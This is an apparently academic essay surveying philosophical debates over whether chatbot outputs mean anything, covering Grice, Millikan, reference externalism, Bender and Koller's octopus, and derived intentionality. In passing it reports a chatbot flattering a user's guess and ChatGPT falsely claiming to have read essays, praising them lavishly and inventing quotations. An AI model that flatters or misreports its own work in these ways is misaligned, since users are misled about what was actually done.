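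A chatbot's reply appears to be addressed to someone, since it answers the user's question and calls them "you". But a form letter also says "you", so whether the reply counts as addressing the user's attention depends on whether there is a goal behind it. On Moore's account, then, whether a machine can mean something depends almost entirely on its goals. This largely removes a difficulty that seemed serious under Grice's recognition clause, that the Assistant would have to represent the user's thoughts about its intentions.

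### Expressing a thought

Wayne Davis went further in *Meaning, Expression, and Thought* (2003) by removing the audience. For Davis, to mean that the last train leaves at ten is to express the thought or belief that it does, and to express a thought is, roughly, to do something as an open indication that one has it. Someone who writes a diary page and burns it the same evening is a difficult case for Griceans, but she still expresses her thoughts, as does a toddler who says "Train!" with nobody there. Intending to indicate a thought may require some idea of what a thought is, so Davis may still require slightly more than the toddler has, but he does not require her to think about anyone else's mind.

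The philosopher Galen Strawson (2018) uses a story to support the idea that language does not require communicative intentions. He describes a community, the As, who have no such intentions and no concept of them. Thoughts occur to them in what seems to be eighteenth-century English, and Strawson claims that they have a language. He calls this more a story than an argument, and a Gricean could ask how the As' words came to mean anything. The story also bases meaning on conscious thought, where Grice based it on intentions, so it does not answer critics who deny that machines have thoughts.

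On Davis's view, the parrot doesn't mean that the train leaves at ten, because no thought about trains lies behind its squawk. Whether the chatbot means it depends on whether the system has that thought and its words express it. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use a similar condition in place of a communicative intention. They grant that speakers need not have explicit beliefs and intentions about how others will interpret them. An implicit intention to assert something is enough, and it consists in the speaker's thought of that thing explaining what she says. They still think that language models fail to meet this condition.

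In some cases, there is some reason to think that no thought explains a chatbot's words. Suppose a user writes "I think the last train is at ten. Is that right?" and the chatbot says yes. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, the philosophers Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić point out that posttraining scores particular texts in particular conversations, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts conveying a given proposition. A system that flatters users could have said yes to eleven as well. If so, no thought that the train leaves at ten explains the reply. But suppose the program has put tonight's timetable into the model's input, and the reply changes to "eleven" when the timetable does, whatever the user guesses. Then something in the system that carries the departure time explains the words. Denying that it is a thought requires an argument about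 what thoughts are, which the flattery example does not provide.

### Functions that words inherit

Millikan's alternative starts from the history of words rather than the minds of their users. It depends on the idea of a selected function, which is easiest to see in biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping, unlike the noise, helps explain why there are hearts today, because it helped animals with hearts survive and have offspring with hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a deformed heart that cannot pump still has that function because it comes from the same line of descent.

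Words also have descendants, because people copy them from one another. When a speaker says "The last train leaves at ten", hearers often believe it and are often better off for it. Speakers benefit too, since they can get people to the station on time. As long as both sides benefit often enough, speakers keep producing such sentences and hearers keep responding as before. Millikan calls the effect that keeps both sides going a stabilising function. The arrangement is a convention because other sounds could have done the same job. Millikan holds that the indicative mood, the grammatical form of plain statements, has the function of producing true beliefs. The imperative has the function of getting people to comply, and survives because they comply often enough. A lie about the train still has the function of producing a true belief, just as a deformed heart still has the function of pumping.

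For Millikan, a thing is about something when it performs its function by mapping onto the world. Having a function isn't enough, since hearts pump blood but are not about blood. A bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. The train sentence works because it corresponds to a departure at ten. Changing "ten" to "eleven" makes it correspond to a different departure, and this mapping determines the conditions under which the sentence is true.

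On this account, the toddler's "Train!" belongs to a long line of uses that drew people's attention to trains, and it has its meaning whether or not she thinks about her father's mind. Her father can also come to believe that there is a train without thinking about her intentions. Millikan accepts that speakers have intentions. People who use the imperative, for example, typically want someone to comply. But she thinks we reason about one another's communicative intentions mainly when we interrupt or exploit the usual automatic process, as when you wonder why your friend has brought up trains over dinner. She later allowed that understanding might involve some unconscious inference even when it feels automatic.

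Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the words of language models meet Millikan's conditions. He requires that the stabilising function help explain why the word appears on a particular occasion. If an ant crawling on a beach traces a sentence in the sand, the match is a coincidence, so the function does not help explain it. A language model learns from an enormous record of people using words for their purposes. To predict where a word will appear next, it has to pick up the factors that lead people to use it, including some that are not explicit in the text. One of these factors is the word's function, which therefore helps explain why the model later produces the word. Grindrod contrasts this with a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. A bigram model might put "train" after "last" without having picked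 up much about what people use "train" for.

The parrot is a problem for this argument. Clerks have repeated the sentence in its hearing for years because the sentence serves its function, so that function indirectly explains the squawk too. Grindrod groups the parrot with the ant, and he can reply that the parrot squawks the sentence whether or not anyone could use the information, whereas a language model produces it in the kinds of situation in which it would serve its function. That reply seems right, but it makes the difference one of degree. One could build a long series of models between a bigram model and a current chatbot, each slightly more sensitive to how people use words, and the argument doesn't establish where in the series meaningful use begins. Perhaps there is no exact point, and we should accept borderline cases here as we do with a toddler's first words. Grindrod also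 concedes that models reach meaningful use by a distinctly non-human route, a massive analysis of past usage.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals instead to the purposes of the system's designers. On this account, a model's outputs can be true or false even though its uses of names do not continue the chains of communication through which people passed those names along.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply to Grindrod that even if Millikan's theory is correct and applies to language models, it doesn't settle whether a model uses the mapping intentionally. It therefore gives no reason to attribute mental properties to the model. This is true, but it is hardly an objection to Grindrod, who sets speech acts and implicature aside and himself doubts that a language model's internal states are about the world in the way mental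 states are. Freire and colleagues also describe the mapping as holding between the model's internal states and the world, whereas in Grindrod's argument it holds between the sentence and the world, and people set it up long before chatbots existed. Their reply is best taken as a warning against inferring "it means what it says" from "its words have a function". On Millikan's account, the chatbot's sentence can be about a train whether or not the Assistant meant anything by it.

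### Does a lower bar help machines as much as children?

In *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025), Attah argues that critics who deny communicative intentions to language models rely on strong Gricean assumptions about how language works in the mind, and that evidence about human beings has made these assumptions untenable. Attah concludes that without them, a fair comparison of humans and models gives no good reason to think that the models lack communicative intentions. According to Freire and colleagues, Attah proposes that a model can have such intentions in a weak sense, explained in terms of "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Humans would differ mainly in having metalinguistic agency, roughly the ability to reflect on their own use of language and direct it.

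Attah's negative argument is stronger than the positive proposal. If people don't go through Gricean reasoning when they announce that coffee is ready, the absence of such reasoning in a chatbot doesn't show that it can't mean what it says. The evidence doesn't fully support Attah's premise, though, because the results with infants are disputed and adults may reason about minds unconsciously. Freire and colleagues object that the positive proposal leaves open whether a rich enough range of possible outputs is sufficient for a communicative intention. A machine that draws words at random from a dictionary has more freedom than any speaker, and it intends nothing. The proposal needs a fuller account of how the system makes its choices, since that is what matters.

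Some philosophers keep Grice's requirement that meaning something involves intentions about other minds. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that language models cannot form intentions about mental states, and so cannot mean anything by what they say. He takes no stand on whether they can form other kinds of intentions. His argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn about causes from statistics alone. In church records from Murcia, Spain, for example, rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the town's church had held prayers for rain within the past month. This seems to be because droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation fits equally well with prayer causing rain. Tiehen concludes that models trained on statistical patterns cannot understand causes.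 He then assumes that understanding belief and desire requires understanding what they cause, and infers that such models cannot understand minds.

Pearl's claim is controversial, as Tiehen says, and it is doubtful that it applies so directly to chatbots. The text they learn from records not only that prayer and rain go together but also people's explanations of why they do, and most of us learned about droughts from explanations too. In posttraining, a model also produces replies and receives scores for them, which is closer to trying something and seeing what happens than to reading parish records. There is also evidence that models keep track of what users want. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that a user's purpose in sending a message could be read from a model's internal states. But when a user wanted something recognised, the default reply respected this only about 65 per cent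 of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Stone and Stojnić cite work suggesting that apparent sensitivity to minds may come from shallow cues, and keeping track of a user's intention is in any case different from having one's own.

Suppose, though, that models do represent what users think and want. The chatbot's problem is then nearly the opposite of the toddler's. Nobody seriously doubts that the toddler wants her father to look at the train, only that she can think about his thoughts. The chatbot may represent its user's thoughts quite well, but it is much less clear that it wants the user to know anything. Accounts such as Moore's no longer require speakers to think about the listener's thoughts, but still require them to want the listener to do or know something, so they settle the toddler's case and leave the chatbot's open.

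In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) warn against holding models to a higher standard than ordinary speakers such as children. They have in mind a lightweight, implicit intention to use a word for whatever one's community uses it for, which children have and ants lack. They leave open whether language models have it too, and note that one could argue that intending anything requires consciousness, an ability to think about minds, or goals of one's own. The warning is fair, but we may still need different evidence of intention for a chatbot than for a child. When a toddler tugs at her father, we recognise her goal partly because she tugs harder if he ignores her and stops when he looks, and partly because we know a great deal about what young children want.

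Stone and Stojnić make this doubt about machines more precise. On a common philosophical view, intending something means committing to it, and so no longer considering options that conflict with it, even good ones. They argue that training makes chatbots choose whatever output is expected to score best, and it isn't clear that this involves commitment to any particular outcome. A chatbot that gives the departure time and then waits for the next question shows little sign of commitment. However, a developer could task a similar system with making sure a traveller knows about the last train. It might send a second message if the first went unanswered, and stop once the traveller replied. That would resemble the toddler's tugging quite closely. A critic who still denied that the system wanted the traveller to know could no longer object that it doesn't think about other minds, and would have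 to say what else wanting requires.

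## Can words mean something when nobody means anything by them?

Suppose that chatbots have no wants or intentions, so that when one outputs "The last train leaves at ten", the words have no speaker meaning. They still look like an English sentence, and most users would call it true if the train leaves at ten and false if it leaves at nine. Some philosophers, however, hold that a string of words has its ordinary meaning on an occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions. On their view, the chatbot's words only look like a sentence.

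In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine that you are walking on a beach and find a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. You read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first. Perhaps the sea is alive and writes poetry, or perhaps erosion produced the marks by coincidence. Knapp and Michaels hold that if it was a coincidence, the marks are not a poem or even words. Later in their story a submarine surfaces, and the scientists on board cheer because their experiment has worked. The marks have authors after all, so you can read them as a poem again.

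Chatbots fit neither version of the story. Engineers built them to write sentences and trained them on human writing, so their sentences are not a coincidence. But no engineer chose the sentence about the train the way the scientists in the submarine presumably chose the poem.

### The argument that chatbots' words are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye side with Knapp and Michaels about the coincidence and extend the verdict to chatbots. Their argument has two premises:

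1. A string of words has a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.
3. So the strings that language models produce have no literal meaning.

They accept that English sentences have meanings, but deny that a chatbot's string is a use of an English sentence, any more than an ant's trail in the sand would be.

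Their main example for the first premise is "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita, an imagined speaker, says this after mistaking a cricket bat caught in a window for the flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners will naturally suppose that she is talking about the cricket bat, and on that reading the sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, what "bat" means here depends on something about Sita rather than on her listeners' reading. They say that it is her intention. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They argue that if a chatbot writes this without any intention, there is no fact about what it says.

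These cases show only that something must determine the meaning when English offers several. For other sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and we could invent endlessly many languages in which the same marks meant different things. Conventions give them meaning, but conventions vary from place to place, so something has to determine which ones apply to a given utterance. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Sita's intention determines which she is speaking. There are limits to this, since she cannot expect a group of Canadians in Toronto to realise that she means the car. But without some intention, and some beliefs about what the words mean, nothing would connect the sounds she makes with one set of conventions instead of another.

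Even if something must select the conventions, it may not have to be an intention of whoever produces the words. Suppose a garage in Leeds has a computer that sends customers a reminder to check the spare wheel in the boot, and nobody reads the reminder before it goes out. The reminder is in British English because of where it comes from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the intention of whoever wrote the template selected British English. But then the selecting intention can be someone else's past intention, and a great many such intentions lie behind a chatbot's words.

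The conclusion also raises the question of how people learn things from chatbots, as they often do. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. On their account, the user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading makes the reply relevant and informative, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning assigned in this way "ersatz meaning". One can give an ant's trail ersatz meaning too, but with a chatbot the pretence often leads to true beliefs.

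### Does "bat" get the same vector whatever it means?

Part of the case for the second premise rests on how language models process text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket, and infer that nothing in the model could settle which one its output is about. Each token does start with a generic vector, but attention adjusts the later vectors to the surrounding text, as it does with "leaves" in "the train leaves".

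*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* uses the word "racket" to explain how training separates a word's senses. At first, the vectors for different occurrences of the word differ only by small random amounts. But the network has to predict words like "tennis" and "serve" near some occurrences, and words like "din" and "banging" near others. Each adjustment of the weights moves the two groups further apart, until the vectors lead the model to the right predictions. Stone and Stojnić cite studies showing that trained models distinguish fine-grained senses of words. When the user asks about the flying mammals, the question has already shaped the later vectors for "bat" by the time the chatbot continues its reply, so "wings" is likely to follow and "wicket" is not. Something in the system therefore distinguishes the animal from the cricket bat.

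Sometimes nothing may distinguish the two senses of an ambiguous word. In most chatbots, attention covers only earlier tokens. If a user asks for a random sentence and the chatbot writes "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing before the word "bat" favours either sense, and the rest of the sentence hardly helps. Here Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that there is no fact about which kind of bat is stuck. But someone who writes the same sentence in a textbook as an example of ambiguity hasn't chosen a sense either, and it would be strange to call that sentence meaningless rather than ambiguous.

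A more important part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case survives. The fact that a network treats two uses of "bat" differently does not show that either group of vectors is about animals. They hold that any set of vectors is open to endlessly many interpretations, and they could say this of the later vectors as well as the first ones. Whether a network's inner states are about anything is also disputed, and a vector that separates two senses is not obviously an intention. The second premise could therefore be true even though one of the reasons for it is false. The correction weakens the first premise more. The bat example seemed to show that an ambiguous word needs a speaker's intention to settle its meaning, but the network has a mechanism that settles it and may not involve any intention.

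Hattiangadi and Schoubye give other reasons for the second premise. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can encode the fact that its vectors stand for words. But this concerns the network's design before training, and what a trained network encodes depends on what it has learned. Their point about randomness is better. Sita chooses between wordings of the same thought, whereas a chatbot draws its next token at random from candidates that may mean incompatible things. Suppose a model gives "ten" a probability of 0.6 and "eleven" a probability of 0.3. Whichever it displays, it is hard to see the reply as expressing a settled belief about the train. The objection is weaker when tonight's timetable is in the input, since almost all the probability may then go to "ten" and "22:00", which mean the same thing.

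### The octopus, and what followed it

A well-known earlier version of the second premise comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable used by two people stranded on separate islands to exchange messages in English. The octopus has never been on land. It notices which words tend to follow which, and becomes so good at predicting replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus still does not know what "coconut" means, because it cannot connect the word with coconuts. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and thought that no system could learn this relation from the words alone.

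They also expected a new problem to expose the octopus as an impostor. In their example, a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks for advice, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. This prediction has failed for machines that learn from text, since chatbots now give sensible advice about many unfamiliar problems. The argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction, because an impostor might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is.

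In the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, Bender and other colleagues went further and called the meaning that readers find in a model's text an illusion. The octopus argument doesn't establish this because, as Mandelkern and Linzen observe, it concerns what a system can learn from text, and a word can have a meaning that its user has never learned. For example, when a child recites a Latin grace at school, the words have a meaning even if the child doesn't know it.

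In an early reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words and concepts, which a model can learn from text. This is most plausible for logical words. Someone who uses "and" correctly will infer "A and B" from the two sentences A and B, and will infer each of them from "A and B". On this account, known as conceptual-role semantics, to follow these rules is to mean *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a simple electrical circuit can have the same structure, because its output is on only when both inputs are on, yet the circuit doesn't mean anything. They conclude that a model's "and" means *and* only if it joins strings that already express something, and they hold that a model's strings don't. That second claim is the conclusion of their main argument, so the objection will persuade only people who already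 accept that conclusion.

The account works less well for nouns. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water". But our word stood for H₂O and theirs for XYZ. Relations between words cannot explain this difference, but the words' histories can, because each community has used its word for a different liquid.

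### Borrowing a word's reference

Externalism, the view that reference depends partly on such facts outside the speaker's head, is the basis of the most developed replies to the sceptics. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* introduces Luke, a logic student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads, in a very short article, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano. He must therefore have referred to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because of a chain of people who passed the name on, starting with people who knew him. Ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand refer to nobody, because no such chain connects their trail to Peano.

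Suppose that a language model has trained on the article that Luke read and writes the same false sentence. Like Luke, it has never met Peano. Its input was only text, but the history of that text connects it to Peano, even though the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name, though they don't claim to know that it does. They compare the model with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through messages on a screen. If Izzy learns to write competent messages about Peano, most of us would accept that they are about Peano. This is a good answer to the octopus argument, since Izzy can refer to coconuts and mathematicians despite being isolated from them. But we naturally imagine that Izzy has intentions, so the case doesn't answer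 the objection that a speaker needs them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this point. They accept externalism, but point out that Saul Kripke, one of its founders, also required an intention. Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reading, a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to borrow it, and a language model cannot do that.

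But Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that the borrower needs very little. In one of their cases, Sita overhears somebody say "A bat is stuck in the window", without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant. Later she reports that someone said that a bat is stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the earlier speaker's intention determines what her report means, and that Sita may not know what she has said. In such cases, the only intention she contributes is to defer to the earlier speaker.

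Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that a machine can also do without the intention to keep a name's reference. Kripke needed this requirement to exclude cases like naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". People are free to put an old name to a new use, and we have to consult their intentions to know whether they have. In Koch's view, a person must intend to keep a name's reference when learning it, but afterwards only needs to have no contrary intention. A language model has no intentions, but its makers designed it to go on using words as people use them in its training texts. This design preserves the reference, as the intention does for a person.

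The philosopher Mitchell Green objected that models do not use words in "just the same way" as the people who wrote the texts. On his view, models learn from statistics over vectors, cannot see that a beach ball is red, and perhaps cannot apologise or warn. Koch seems right to reply, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that none of this matters for reference. The causal theory was meant to explain how people can refer to things they could not recognise, and a person who was unable to apologise could still refer to Peano.

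The appeal to design has a different problem. A user can tell a chatbot that the family aardvark is called Napoleon and ask for a bedtime story. The chatbot will write about Napoleon digging for termites, and nobody will take the story to be about the emperor. So the design does not ensure that a name keeps the reference it had in the training texts. Koch could reply that the user named the aardvark and the chatbot is continuing the user's practice. That is a fair reply, but the model must then somehow continue the right practice when there are several. Hattiangadi and Schoubye press a similar point against another externalist theory, on which a name refers to the main source of the information that the system associates with it. If most of the training text about people called Muhammad concerns the boxer, they say, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring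 to the boxer. A model whose vectors depend on context can separate the boxer from the customer, much as it separates the two kinds of bat, so the problem is less serious than it would be if the model had only one vector for each name.

Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) takes up the arguments that Kripke and Keith Donnellan used to overturn the theory that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's description of its bearer. Pepp drops the requirement of an intention instead of looking for a substitute. Emma Borg relies on semantic deference, in which words get their meaning from the community their user defers to. Whether this avoids the need for an intention depends on what deferring is. If a speaker has to decide to defer, the machine still needs an intention. But if deferring only requires that one's use of a word depend in the right way on other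 people's use of it, language models defer about as thoroughly as anything could.

Names are also a small part of language. Baggio and Murphy object to Mandelkern and Linzen that externalism covers only a narrow class of expressions. It is hard to see how anyone could introduce "if" or "most" by pointing at something and naming it. The rules for "and" may explain its meaning better than any chain of communication does, so a full defence of meaningful output would probably need both kinds of account.

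### How low is the bar?

*Large Language models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green, 2025) proposes an account that covers all words at once. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks"), aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb but not of what the sentence means. The words keep their Swahili meaning, and the speaker may even have said something true. If dust settles on a table in the shape of the same sentence, there are no words on the table, because grammar played no part in how the dust settled. According to Green, a phatic act requires only producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Language models do this very well, so their words are real words with their usual meanings, even if the models do not grasp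 those meanings.

Koch replies that Austin's definition requires more, since the speaker must utter words "as belonging to" a vocabulary and a grammar, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. If a competent English speaker coughs and the noise sounds exactly like "go", the speaker has not uttered a word. But Green can explain this without mentioning intentions, since the speaker's knowledge of grammar played no part in the cough. A greater difficulty for Green is that sensitivity to grammar doesn't seem necessary. The station loudspeaker has none, and "The last train leaves at ten" still means what it usually does when the recording plays. At best, then, Green has described only one of the ways words can have meaning without a speaker who means them.

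*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* is the source of the slogan that meaning is "a low bar". Stone and Stojnić present the debate as three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbots' talk is meaningful, that meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and that chatbots lack them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people as well.

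Stone and Stojnić's evidence comes from slips of the tongue. In the usual psychological models of speech, a speaker's concept activates an entry in a mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related entries. The speaker's mind selects the most active entry, which is normally the right one but sometimes a related one. So a person who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". This is a false statement about rats, although the speaker did not intend to mention them. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a speaker utters depends on which entry the speaker's mind selected, and that the entry's history connects it with other people's uses of the word. This also explains the case of the bat in the window, where Sita used the word for the animal because that was the word she selected.

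They think a chatbot's sentence gets its meaning in much the same way. The network has learned words from how people use them and chooses among them when it writes, as the separate vectors for the two senses of "racket" suggest. The network doesn't have to take part in the conventions of English, as long as its output fits them. They compare the network to a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

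The slips are weaker evidence than Stone and Stojnić need, because the quiz contestant who did not intend to say "rats" presumably did intend to speak English and to answer the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could give up the claim that each word needs its own intention and still hold that a speaker needs some general intention to use the language. The chess program is better evidence against this weaker requirement, because it has no general intention to play chess and we still count its moves. Somebody set the program up to play chess, but somebody also set the chatbot up to write English, and neither person chose the particular move or sentence.

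Stone and Stojnić defend a similar view of pronouns. They discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers tend to take "her" as a slip for "him", although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would make perfect sense if it referred to her. Even when the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher, the sentence sounds like a mistake. If intentions fixed what pronouns refer to, the explanation ought to help. Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule of English makes the pronoun in the second clause pick up the person in the same position in the first. Such rules would also apply to a chatbot's pronouns, but they don't always determine what a pronoun refers to by themselves. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Stanley if the sentence compares two attacks on Stanley, and Phil if Liz was taking revenge.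 We can use the rule to work out who was poked only once we know which kind of sentence it is, and there may sometimes be no fact about which kind a chatbot's sentence is.

They also argue that critics of chatbots need the output to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. The chatbot claimed to be reading every word, praised the essays extravagantly and quoted lines that were not in them. Anyone who says that it made false claims and invented quotations is treating its sentences as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the sentences are false on the interpretation that readers naturally give them, and that this interpretation involves a pretence. The reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on the pretence. A user who misses the last train because a chatbot said that it left at eleven would have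 to say that the chatbot's sentence would have been false if someone had written it, although it is simpler to say that the sentence was false.

### Photocopiers, libraries and new names

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) build on this point in their account of chatbots, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have said without saying anything of its own. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, and in the thousandth copy of the biography it still does, but only because of what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. Nobody has to supervise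 the copying. If a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier that was making copies by accident, the copies would still be about Shakespeare. By the same reasoning, the ticket-office parrot may be a sort of recording, and its squawk may mean that the last train leaves at ten even though the parrot means nothing by it.

The difficulty is that chatbots write sentences that are not copies of anything. Lederman and Mahowald address this by considering two simpler machines. The first draws single words at random from human texts and prints them. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but a string of them has no meaning as a whole, even if by luck it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The second machine takes a human sentence and swaps the names in it for other names. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even though nobody has said it before.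 The second machine's output has meaning as a whole because it depends on the structure of the human sentence.

For language models, grammar alone is not enough to do this, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the relevant property is intelligibility. Models that learn from intelligible text write intelligible text, and if they had learned from gibberish they would write gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this dependence lets the meaning of the sentences the models learned from carry over to the new ones. It also distinguishes a chatbot from the sea, because the wave would have left the same marks even if Wordsworth and everyone else had written only gibberish.

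Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with another imaginary language, English\*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English\* text with the same statistics would end up with the same weights and write the same strings. They argue that the model is therefore sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copies whether the marks were in English or English\*, and they agree that photocopies are meaningful. An externalist expects identical machines to produce words with different meanings if the words have different histories, just as "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth. It is also doubtful that the statistics could stay the same. If "umbrella" meant *breakfast*, people would presumably not use the word mainly when it rained.

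Lederman and Mahowald think that names a model makes up are a harder problem for the comparison with libraries. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and give true facts so that they could guess who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training texts. In a second task, the model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, so even the things the names refer to did not exist before.

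If a library cannot coin names, perhaps the reference comes from human intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources. Human raters influence a model in posttraining, but models without that training also seem to write meaningful text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the makers' intentions. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, only the first team's model would write meaningful text, which is an odd result. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if the prompt had come about by chance. Readers might also supply the meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald find the most promising proposal. But readers can also understand the marks on the beach, so this proposal needs some other way to exclude those marks.

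Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This is evidence of a real intention if interpretationism is true. Interpretationism is the view that having an intention consists in behaving in ways that are well explained by attributing that intention.

Stone and Stojnić think that the description of Starlight is enough to settle whom the name refers to, without any intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and gives facts that fit Robespierre. They think the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This is less obvious than they suggest, because one could equally say that the friend made false statements about Barras, just as Luke's text was about Peano although what it said was true of Gödel. The chatbot's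 case is easier, because there is no sign that it had anyone else in mind. Under the game's instructions, the new name stands for a real person and the facts are true of that person. Together with the facts, this picks out Robespierre, in the way that "Call the man in the corner Jim" gives that man a name. The rules for introducing names may therefore explain the reference without relying on the model's intentions.

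This explanation would no longer work if the game were changed slightly. Suppose the chatbot says only that it has chosen somebody and will call them Marion Starlight, and the user has to ask questions. The chatbot's first answer is that Starlight was French. At this point, nothing on the screen shows whether Starlight is Robespierre, Napoleon or Joan of Arc. If the name already refers to Robespierre, something inside the model must make it do so, and that would be hard to distinguish from an intention to talk about him.

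## Is borrowed aboutness different from the real thing?

If the chatbot has chosen Robespierre before it gives the first clue about Marion Starlight, some state inside it must already be about him. A researcher might find a pattern of numbers inside the network and label it "Robespierre", but we would still need to ask whether the pattern would be about Robespierre if nobody read it that way. Philosophers call this the question of whether its aboutness is original or derived.

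### A map, a thermometer and a thought

A railway map is about stations because someone drew it to show them and passengers read it that way. If a knitting club used the same map as a pattern for a jumper, it would be about stitches for the club. The map's aboutness is derived, since it depends on what its makers and users have in mind.

Your thought that the last train leaves at ten doesn't seem to depend on anyone else in this way. It is about the train even if you never mention the thought and nobody guesses you have it. If a thought needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on, so it seems some aboutness must be original.

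A thermometer is harder to classify. Its mercury rises in the heat whether or not anyone looks, so the mercury's height is a natural sign of temperature. But suppose the thermometer hangs in the sun and shows 30 degrees when the air is at 20. We call it wrong because we use it to measure the air, even though it correctly shows the temperature of its own glass. The correlations exist without us, but we choose which one the thermometer is supposed to show.

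A photocopied sentence can be true or false even though its aboutness is only derived. Speaker meaning seems to need more. On most of the accounts we have met, a speaker who means that the last train leaves at ten must have a thought or intention with roughly that content. If a chatbot's inner states are about trains only in the way that a map is about stations, then we have read any such thought into the chatbot, and it has no thought of its own to express.

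### The Chinese Room

Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a computer program could never be enough for original aboutness. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail.

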